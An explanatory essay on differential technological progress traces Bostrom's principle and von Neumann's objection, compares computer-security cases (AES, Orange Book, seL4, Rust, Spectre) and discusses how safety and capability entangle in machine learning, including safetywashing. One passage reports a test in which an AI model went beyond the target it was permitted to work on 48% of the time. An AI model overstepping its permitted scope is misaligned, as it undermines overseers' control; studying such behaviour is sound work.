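# Differential technological progress: separating safety improvements from general advances in AI

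## What differential progress means and how the idea reached AI research

Differential progress means advancing risk-reducing technologies and knowledge faster than those that increase risk. The idea comes from people writing about global catastrophes, who applied it to whole technologies such as vaccines and biological weapons. AI researchers have since used it more narrowly to mean improving a system's safety beyond what advances in its general abilities would bring anyway.

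Suppose a company trains a language model larger than its last one and tests both for truthfulness. The test has 100 questions on which many people hold a false belief, such as whether lightning ever strikes the same place twice. The old model gets 50 right and the new one 65. The company reports this as progress on safety, because people have good reason to want AI systems that do not mislead them. But the new model also learned from more text, and knowing more facts about lightning would improve its answers about lightning even if its tendency to mislead people had not changed. Nobody can tell from the two scores whether the model has become safer or only better informed.

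### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that runs on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model with an algorithm that adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the program predicts its training data well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Where developers have not published the figure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) estimate it in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety tests, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. By this common rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

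After this long first round, developers usually fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning turns a base model, which just continues the text a user types in, into a chat model that answers questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The truthfulness test above is one, and others consist of school mathematics problems, medical exam questions or common-sense puzzles. Researchers use a range of benchmarks to judge a model's general capabilities, meaning how well it does across ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning and action. A safety property is a feature of a system that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as honesty or resistance to manipulation. Although honesty is clearly a safety property, a given truthfulness benchmark may mostly measure general capabilities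 rather than honesty.

### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and funders do have some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He put special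 weight on technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could mount an attack, because widely shared knowledge is very hard to take back. In his view, a development that helped attack and defence equally was neutral for security unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible". This early version of the idea therefore depended heavily on who judged which countries were responsible.

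Bostrom may have given up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks it plausible that public opposition has stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, without an outright ban, by making them too costly to develop. In the chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviews many attempts to hold technologies back and finds a rough pattern. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply and out of sight. US export controls on encryption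 failed in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily, whereas the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has largely held. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, so although slowing dangerous work is more feasible than Bostrom's paper suggests, it is not enough to rely on alone.

### Why order matters if everything arrives in the end

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the main passages of which are quoted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum. The book sets out the technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg traces to a 2009 paper by Bostrom. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is much harder to dismiss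 as a claim about important capabilities, such as flight or gene editing, than as a claim about every possible machine, which would be false. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple ones will never exist.

If the conjecture is right, steering research can look futile. Bostrom says that when a policymaker proposes cutting funding for a risky field, scientists respond that someone else will do the work anyway, so the cut would achieve nothing. He observes that almost nobody uses this argument against a funding increase, although it would apply equally well. The obvious explanation is self-interest, but he adds a more charitable one. A technology may bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everyone. A country that expects the harm regardless may decide that it might as well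 take the benefit. Every country can reason this way, and the expectation then helps bring about the harm.

Bostrom answers the futility argument by arguing that a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding can change all of these even if the invention itself is inevitable. To illustrate the point about timing with invented numbers, suppose that a new weapon will appear in year 10 and the defence against it in year 30, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total chance over those twenty years is about 33%. If funders bring the defence forward by ten years, or delay the weapon by ten, the chance falls to about 18%, even though both inventions still arrive. If instead everything speeds up by ten years, the weapon appears now and the defence in year 20, so the chance stays at about 33%.

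That last result separates differential progress from progress in general. The AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would be a good deal more pleasant, he writes, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. The forum introduction, which also quotes Christiano, mentions counterarguments that faster growth might itself bring large long-term benefits, perhaps even a lower risk of extinction. Those arguments need a further reason why growth would increase protection more than danger. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal on its own. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and believes the reverse order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

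The principle is hard to apply, as Bostrom's own paper shows. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies most worth speeding up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the arrival of self-copying nanomachines and the development of defences against them. Nielsen replies that this is far from obvious, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make the situation worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and Nielsen wonders whether judgements about which technologies to speed up simply follow whatever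 people fear most at the time.

### Von Neumann's objection

The strongest challenge to selective progress long predates the principle. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial civilisation was running out of room. For a century and a half it had relieved its tensions by spreading over more territory, but its effects now extended across the whole earth. He considered holding back particular dangerous technologies as a remedy, but rejected it as a "pseudosolution".

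Von Neumann gave several reasons against prohibiting harmful technologies. He wrote that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, holding back any one part would require halting all technological progress. More immediately, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He drew on the experience of military secrecy, which had kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years at a time. He thought a division of any field into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten. Because the techniques are so close, countries would also have an incentive to ignore a ban, since doing so would give them both the useful technique and the military one. Enforcement would therefore have to be worldwide, but an authority strong enough to manage it could exist only if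 the underlying international problem had already been resolved. He also believed that prohibition ran against the whole spirit of the industrial age.

Most of this counts against permanent prohibition, but differential development only requires a change in relative speed. If a defence needs eight years to reach everyone, a separation that lasts ten is long enough. Von Neumann conceded that even a few years' gain may be important in military secrecy, but he assumed that a separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last, an assumption Bostrom's principle drops.

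Von Neumann's point about lions and lambs still applies, however. Advancing protection ahead of danger requires telling the two apart and working on only one of them, at least for a few years. If every step towards a useful technique is also a step towards a harmful one, no one can speed up one relative to the other. How often that happens surely varies by field. A stockpile of protective masks would do little to help an attacker, while research into how viruses escape the immune system could help both vaccine makers and weapon makers. The larger language model with the better truthfulness score looks like an example of the problem von Neumann described, since the training that raised its score also made it more capable in general.

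Von Neumann expected any search for automatically safe channels of progress to end in frustration, and he recommended day-to-day judgement instead.

### Wider versions of the idea

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended Bostrom's principle from technologies to ideas in general under the name "differential intellectual progress". They recommended putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of intellectual progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. The wider wording matters for AI because much of the relevant work, such as a proof or a testing method, is not a technology in the usual sense. Publishing a finding can also raise risk years before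 anybody builds a product on it.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took the idea to a different audience, the people who study and set innovation policy. Their model is climate policy, where the early advance of low-emission technologies has shown that timing can be a tool against a harmful outcome. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives their principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." The team's forum post announcing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts the technologies worth advancing by how they act on a risky one:

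- Safety technologies modify the risky technology so that it does less harm. Sandberg's example is equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power plants.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the danger from it. A vaccine against a pathogen that someone might use as a weapon does this.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as wind and solar power do in place of coal.

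The classes mainly help funders remember to look beyond the dangerous technology itself. Assigning a technology to a class does not show whether it has reduced risk. For example, Sandberg mentions that petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary. Anyone in the nineteenth century who judged that substitution by its effect on whales would have approved of it, but burning petroleum is now a leading source of the emissions that low-carbon substitutes are meant to reduce.

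Sandbrink and colleagues say that using the principle requires someone to foresee, or at least identify, a technology's effects and someone to be able to alter its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. They also present it as one lens among several, which can suggest policies for fuller examination. The journal version, renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes essentially the same proposal.

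Nielsen is more worried about the condition of foresight. He accepts that flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering clearly reduce risk, but finds that well-informed people give opposite answers about newer technologies, each calling their own answer obvious. Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" missile shield of the 1980s looks purely defensive, yet many analysts argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Some people see deliberately cooling the planet as protection against climate change, while others fear that it would disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it. Nielsen doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide the funding it now receives. He provisionally advises having independent evaluators with different backgrounds re-examine the classification regularly, which is similar to von Neumann's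 day-to-day judgement.

### From technologies to single research results

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika applied the question to individual pieces of machine-learning research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They asked researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how safe a system is relative to how capable it is. Ren and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as steering AI towards systems safer than those that rising capability would produce by default. They characterise the 2022 paper as a philosophical discussion with only narrow empirical analysis. That is partly a judgement on their own earlier work, since Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote the 2024 study.

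Ren and colleagues give the definition that AI researchers can most readily use. They define differential safety progress as "technical improvements that disproportionately improve safety properties of AI systems relative to other attributes". Under this definition, a method can also improve capabilities, as long as it improves safety more. A higher safety score alone is not enough, because the score may have risen along with everything else. The definition doesn't specify how to compare gains in different attributes. For example, there is no natural way to say whether 15 points on a truthfulness test outweigh 15 points on a mathematics test. Ren and colleagues use a statistical comparison across many models to get around this problem.

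To apply the definition to the company with the larger model, we compare its score with those of existing models of similar general capability. If other companies' models of that class also get about 65 of the 100 questions right, the new model has the score its general capability would predict, and the company has made no differential progress on truthfulness. Presenting the result as a safety advance would be what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Suppose instead that the company had kept its old model, fine-tuned it with a new method, and raised the score from 50 to 65 while its results in mathematics, medicine and common sense stayed the same. General capability could not explain that gain, so the company would have a good claim to differential progress, provided that the test measures truthfulness.

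Bostrom's principle and this definition have the same motive but apply to different things. Bostrom was concerned with the order in which the world gets its technologies, and he judged that order by the risk to humanity. Ren and colleagues compare properties of AI systems with one another. Under their definition, a model that is better at biology than its predecessor, but no more honest and no harder to manipulate, shows no differential safety progress. It may still be differential development in Bostrom's sense if vaccine developers can use it well before anyone can use it to make weapons. Bostrom's 2002 case for hurrying superintelligence had the same form. Conversely, a method can make models more honest without making them more capable and still do little to reduce the risk to humanity, for instance if its main effect is that a company releases a dangerous system sooner. When an applicant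 tells a funder that a project advances safety differentially, the funder needs to know whether the claim is about an AI system or about the order in which technologies will arrive, because benchmark scores that support the first claim are weak evidence for the second.

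## How computer security tells protection apart from performance

Ren and colleagues contrast AI with ordinary computer systems, where "performance and security improvements are more readily distinguishable". They add that if the two were as entangled there as they are in AI, people might present mere gains in speed as security research. They make the comparison in passing and don't argue for it. Most of the history of computer security supports them, though in some cases engineers made computers faster and, without knowing it, less secure.

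Suppose an office keeps everyone's files on one computer. The owner worries that an employee with an account might read a colleague's files, and sets a rule that the computer must never show a file to anyone its author has not approved. One engineer adds a check of the permissions list each time someone opens a file. Employees still get every file they are entitled to, but each takes 2% longer to open. A second engineer installs a faster disk, and files open in half the time. Nobody could credibly call the faster disk a security improvement, because a snooping employee can read the same files as before.

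The comparison is easy because the owner has described an attacker and written down what that attacker must not be able to do, and because engineers can time the machine as it does the same job. Security engineers call the description of the attacker a threat model. The written rule is part of a specification, which states how the system must behave. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) points out that anyone who calls a system secure is judging it by some criteria, even if they never state them.

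### The contest for the AES cipher

Between 1997 and 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a public contest to choose a cipher for sensitive government information. A cipher uses a secret key to turn readable text into text that looks random. NIST required every entry to encrypt text in blocks of 128 bits, using keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It received fifteen acceptable designs from twelve countries and cut them to five finalists. NIST put security first when judging them, according to Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Cost, which covered speed, memory and licensing, came second, together with design features such as flexibility and simplicity.

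The main attacker in this contest could collect huge numbers of encrypted texts, often of passages the attacker had chosen, and wanted to work out the key. Trying every key works against any cipher in principle, but even with the shortest key it takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average. Cryptographers found no faster attack that worked against any complete finalist. Each cipher repeats a scrambling step, called a round, and cryptographers did break weakened versions with fewer rounds. The gap between the number of rounds they had attacked and the number in the full cipher gave NIST a rough idea of the cipher's safety margin.

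NIST measured speed separately from security. In one study on a 32-bit processor, the finalist Serpent needed 953 processor cycles to encrypt a block and its rival Rijndael needed 362. Another study looked at smart cards, such as bank cards, where a thief can infer the key by measuring the power the chip draws. Masking defends against this by mixing random bits into the calculation and removing them at the end. It takes extra cycles but produces the same encrypted text, so those cycles serve only to protect the key.

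| Finalist | Rounds attacked, longest key | Cycles per block on a smart card | Cycles with masking | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 of 16 core rounds | 9,425 | 73,327 | 7.8 times |
| RC6 | 15 of 20 | 5,964 | 46,282 | 7.8 times |
| Rijndael | 9 of 14 | 7,086 | 13,867 | 2.0 times |
| Serpent | 9 of 32 | 15,687 | 49,495 | 3.2 times |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | 19,274 | 36,694 | 1.9 times |

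The first column is less exact than it looks. A round of one cipher may do twice the work of a round of another, and the attack on MARS ignored the 16 extra mixing rounds that surround its core. A simple design may also attract more attackers during a short contest and so look weaker than a complicated one. For these reasons, NIST refused to reduce security to a single score.

Security and speed were not independent, either. Adding rounds makes a cipher harder to break but slower to run. With its longest key, Rijndael uses 14 rounds instead of 10, which is 40% more, and in the 32-bit study it took 503 cycles instead of 362, or 39% more. Nechvatal and colleagues therefore write that speed "cannot be studied independently of security". But this trade-off makes it harder to mislead people. A designer who sped up a cipher by removing rounds could hardly present the result as a security advance,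 since everyone would expect it to be weaker. In AI, the larger model is often better at both ordinary tasks and the safety test, so it is much easier to present a general improvement as a safety advance.

NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough and chose Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST rated Rijndael's security margin only "adequate" and those of MARS, Serpent and Twofish high. It chose Rijndael for its overall combination of qualities, including consistently good speed and very low memory use. Because NIST could tell security from speed, it could decide knowingly how much of each it wanted.

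### Why the Orange Book disappointed

The US Defense Department had tried something more ambitious in 1983 with a scheme for rating whole computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The scheme addressed a problem that arose with the shared computers of the late 1960s, on which people without security clearance might work alongside classified files. Lipner (2015), who had worked on the problem since the early 1970s and reviewed the document itself, tells its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

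The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users decided who could see their files. From B1 upwards, the system had to label information by its classification and keep it from anyone without the matching clearance, even if a user wanted to share it. The higher classes required more evidence that the controls worked, and A1 required a verified design.

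At first the scheme separated security from performance. IBM expected a C2 rating for RACF, a security add-on for its mainframes, but in 1984 RACF got only C1. According to Lipner, discussion at the time centred on a missing control that would stop a new file from containing data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, included it and received C2 at about the same time. Buyers could see which product had the protection, and IBM could not use speed to make up for lacking it.

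Above that level, evaluators had to guess what the criteria meant by phrases such as "named objects", and software makers disputed their guesses. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what they meant. An online forum set up to discuss the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. In one entry from 1988, "security relevant" covers "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Companies hired staff to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own programmers did not use.

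Customers did not want the stronger protection. The planners had expected companies to start at C2 and move up, but by the end of 1990 only 20 evaluations had been completed, and just two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. In a military trial, email under the strict labelling rules was almost unusable. The government then required C2 products for national security work, and evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, mostly in the lower classes. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial software and found that evaluated products held up no better than others. By 2014 the American successor to the scheme had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

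Lipner thinks the scheme probably did more harm than good, although it made companies take security more seriously and eventually led to international cooperation on evaluation. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the wider effort to set security standards and test against them "at best a partial success". The failure matters for AI because it happened even though nobody had confused security with speed. A test that measures something quite distinct from performance can still be a poor measure of protection if it checks for features that attackers can get around or that users will not accept.

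### Proving that a kernel follows its rules

Evaluators have less to argue about when a computer can check whether a program obeys its specification. Researchers in Australia did this for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else on the machine). They wrote an exact description of what the kernel should do in every situation, then proved mathematically that the program does that and nothing else. As long as its assumptions hold, the proof covers every situation, including those that testers never try.

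Building and verifying seL4 took a lot of work for such a small program. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line it verified. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools. A post from the team, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the cost at under $400 a line, excluding one-off investments in tools and proof libraries. An earlier kernel built in similar circumstances, without a proof, had cost between a third and half as much.

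Most of this burden fell on the developers. The finished kernel ran about as fast as comparable kernels without proofs, so a buyer comparing only speed would have seen little difference. The team could also add a speed improvement and check it against the same specification. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a verified "fastpath", a shortcut for messages between programs. If the proof still holds after such a change, the kernel is faster and still meets its specification.

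The first proof assumed that both the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, were correct. Klein and colleagues later proved that the translated code matched the original, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but they still assumed that the hardware was correct.

Few organisations can afford this much care. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, cite a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year to maintain. It had about 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. At those rates, the NASA program would contain about 4 bugs, and an ordinary program of the same size would contain between 6,000 and 20,000.

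### Memory-safe languages

An easier approach is to make one kind of mistake impossible. In C, a programmer can reserve space for 100 numbers and then accidentally write a 101st, which overwrites whatever the computer keeps next to them. An attacker who controls that extra number may be able to take over the machine. Williams-King and colleagues attribute about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year to errors of this kind, called memory-safety errors. Languages such as Python, Go and Rust prevent nearly all of them. Rust does much of the checking before the program runs, so the program loses little speed. Programmers have to mark any code that bypasses Rust's safety rules as "unsafe".

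*Security Mindset*, written by a practitioner after more than twenty years in computer security, explains why this works better than fixing flaws one at a time. One client's website had the same weakness every year because the client kept writing filters against the last attack instead of correcting the way its pages handled text. The practitioner spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of web vulnerability impossible, and found workable methods for roughly 80% of vulnerabilities. Many of these methods took powers away from programmers, such as direct control of memory. This is a real loss for programmers who need those powers, but most web programmers don't need them.

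Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the best-known large test. Google began writing much of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and, by Google's count of November 2025, less than 20%. The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws multiplied. Google also estimated that Android's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. Some of that gap may exist because attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the older code.

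Google also reported gains in productivity, which complicate the example. Its programmers had to withdraw changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and the Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. The teams that took up Rust may have differed from the others, so the language may not explain all of the difference, but a measure adopted for security probably also made software quicker to produce. By Ren and colleagues' definition, it can still count as differential progress if security improved more than productivity did. Vulnerabilities and review time have no common unit, but vulnerabilities fell a thousandfold while review time fell by a quarter, so there is little doubt that security improved more. It is harder to say whether the world would be safer if everyone, including people who write malicious software, could program faster.

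### When faster machines were less secure

AES shows how speed can undermine security. Fast AES software saves time by looking up parts of the calculation in precomputed tables. A lookup takes less time if the entry is already in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The entries that AES looks up depend on the key, so the timing reveals something about the key. Nechvatal and colleagues had described table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks", which was one reason they considered Rijndael easy to defend. *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (Bernstein, 2004) later demonstrated a simple attack that uses this timing to recover some of the key's bits.

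In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein later plotted the timings on five kinds of processor and wrote that the claim that constant-time lookups are easy "was, and is, incorrect". Software can avoid the leak by calculating the values with basic logical operations, a method called bitslicing. But Mantel, Weber and Koepf (2017) found that the table versions, which programmers use for their speed, were still widespread and often vulnerable.

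The same weakness appeared on a much larger scale in January 2018, when researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. A processor often reaches a fork in a program before it has the data that decides which way to go. Since the 1990s, fast processors have avoided waiting by guessing the likelier path and working ahead, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Designers had treated the discarded work as harmless, but it leaves traces in the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes the processor to guess wrongly while running someone else's program, making it briefly load data from a location that depends on a secret. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which location it was. Meltdown exploited a related shortcut, in which many processors worked briefly with protected data before enforcing the ban on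 reading it. The attack let an ordinary program read the operating system kernel's memory.

The main repair for Meltdown hides most of the kernel's memory while an ordinary program is running. This makes switching between the program and the kernel slower, so the overall slowdown depends on how often a program switches. Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, estimated in early 2018 that the repair would slow the company's cloud servers by 0.1% to 6% before tuning. Programs produced the same results with or without the repair, so engineers could measure the slowdown as directly as they could when masking a cipher.

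These cases qualify the claim by Ren and colleagues without refuting it. Engineers can separate protection from performance, but only for attacks they have thought of. No chip maker had sold speculative execution as a security feature, and once researchers had described the attack, engineers could measure speed and leakage separately. Before that, the industry spent about two decades measuring the gains in speed but not the loss of security, because it did not usually consider attackers who could time the cache. A proof like the one for seL4 would not have revealed the problem, since it assumed that the hardware was correct.

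### Flaw-finding tools and the dispute over disclosure

A permissions check is no use to an attacker, but a tool that finds flaws works for anyone who runs it. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program vast numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. Each crash may reveal a flaw that the program's maker can repair or an attacker can exploit. AI systems that find software flaws pose the same problem on a larger scale. Attackers also have an easier task, because they often need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.

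Knowledge of a flaw can also help both attackers and defenders, and security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish it. Supporters of immediate publication say that companies ignore private warnings and that users cannot protect themselves from flaws they don't know about. Opponents say that publication helps attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves, while many users take months to install a fix. In a 2010 study of software makers, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This finding supports the argument that publication puts pressure on companies, but it does not show whether users end up safer.

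Most researchers now compromise by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Hardware flaws can take longer to fix. Google told chip makers about the Spectre flaw in June 2017, seven months before the public heard of it.

Much of the dispute depends on how many flaws there are to find. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that if a program contains many flaws, a defender who finds one has probably not found the one an attacker would have used next. Fixing it then does little good, and announcing it puts everyone who is slow to update at risk. He saw no clear sign in the data that software was running out of flaws. Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security, and found that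 people were discovering its older flaws at a declining rate. Finding flaws therefore seems to protect software more when its makers fix them quickly and add few new ones. The same flaw-finding tool could do more harm than good when used on neglected software, so nobody can classify it as protective just by examining how it works.

### The conditions for separation

Security engineers spoke of assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a system will resist attack, and overhead, meaning the extra resources protection requires, rather than differential progress. Bostrom introduced his version of that term in 2002, after the Orange Book had been replaced and NIST had chosen its cipher. Some of the engineers' work was similar in practice. NIST ranked security above cost, and Google moved new Android code to languages that remove a major source of flaws. But engineers were usually trying to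 protect particular systems with acceptable overhead, without asking whether protection in general was advancing faster than danger. The argument over disclosure came closest to Bostrom's question, because both sides had to weigh what attackers and defenders would gain from the same information.

The cases suggest five conditions under which people can tell an improvement in protection from an improvement in performance. Anyone who claims the same for a piece of AI research can check it against them:

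1. Someone has described the attacker or the failure, including what access and knowledge the attacker has. The description needs revising when a new kind of attack appears, as it did after Spectre.
2. A written rule states what the system must not do, and independent evaluators would agree on whether the system has broken it. The Orange Book often fell short here.
3. Developers can add or remove the protection while the system goes on doing the same job, so that they can measure what the protection costs.
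4. The evidence of protection would not improve merely because the system had become faster or more capable.
5. The evidence covers more than the attacks people have already tried. A proof can achieve this within its assumptions, and so can a language that rules out a whole class of mistakes.

Systems that learn their behaviour from data rarely meet all five. Safetywashing depends mainly on the fourth not being met. More training alone can raise a language model's truthfulness score, whereas a faster disk doesn't change the office's permissions list.

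## Why safety and capability are hard to separate in machine learning

A language model has no separate safety component, like an office computer's permissions check, that an engineer can add or remove. The training that teaches it chemistry and grammar adjusts the same parameters as the training that teaches it to refuse a dangerous request, so a change aimed at one often affects the other. Some gains in general ability make a model safer and others make it more dangerous, while some safety research mainly makes models more capable.

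### General skill raises safety scores

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika list kinds of ordinary capability research that also serve safety goals. One is pretraining, a long first round of training on broad data. Suppose a company trains a program to recognise road signs using a few thousand clear photographs. The program may rely on accidental features of those photographs, such as blue sky behind the sign, and fail in fog. If the company first trains it on millions of varied pictures, the program learns shapes that are still visible in fog. It becomes more robust, meaning it keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions. It also reads more signs correctly in good weather, so the same training has made it both safer and more capable.

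A better model of the world can also make an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, safer. A household robot sent to fetch a book may knock over a vase because it can't predict that the vase will fall. A more capable robot can predict this and go around. But prediction helps only if training has also taught the robot to avoid breaking things. A robot rewarded only for speed may predict the fall and take the shorter route anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a distinction from moral philosophy to explain that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

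When a new model is both safer and more capable, it can be hard to tell why it is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports record results in science and software. It also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits alignment work, among other things, and may well be right. But a more capable model also finds fewer tasks difficult, so it has less reason to try to get around its limits. The two percentages are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributed.

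Even a real safety improvement may not reduce total harm. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model oversteps its limits half as often per task, but people give it ten times as many tasks, it will overstep five times as often overall.

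### A safety goal can contain a capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a user asks a model when a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932. If the model has learned the wrong date and answers 1930, it is inaccurate but honest. It is also well calibrated if it says it is 60% sure and the answers it gives with that confidence are right 60% of the time. If it has learned the right date but answers 1930 because the user has just said so, it is dishonest. Training on more text would probably correct the wrong date, but it would not stop the model from telling users what they want to hear.

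Of accuracy, calibration and honesty, only accuracy is plainly a general capability. A model with little knowledge can still be well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low, and it can be honest about its few beliefs. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise researchers who want to clearly improve safety to work on calibration and honesty.

A badly chosen measure can mix accuracy back in. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues show that it is the sum of two terms. If *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, the calibration term is the average of (*p* − *c*)² and the refinement term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The refinement term shrinks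 as a model becomes highly accurate, however badly it judges its own confidence. Two invented models answering yes-or-no questions show the effect:

| Model | Share right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets the better Brier score even though it is worse calibrated. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models. For that, they recommend the square root of the score's calibration term, which barely correlates with accuracy.

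Honesty is harder to measure, because a tester has to establish what the model represents as true before comparing that with its answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest analysing the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't fully check themselves, is similarly hard to separate from capabilities. Its supporters argue that without it, nobody could tell whether a superhuman system's code was subtly malicious. However, a method that reliably finds errors in difficult proofs also gives developers a signal for training models to write better proofs. Ren and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on improving performance in mathematics.

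### People prefer competent answers

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Suppose a programmer asks why a program crashes, and one answer finds the error while the other is polite but wrong. Most people would choose the first, and training on many such choices pushes the model towards finding errors. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that training on preferences about tasks such as summarising and coding can amount to making models more intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models". They call this a capabilities externality, a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

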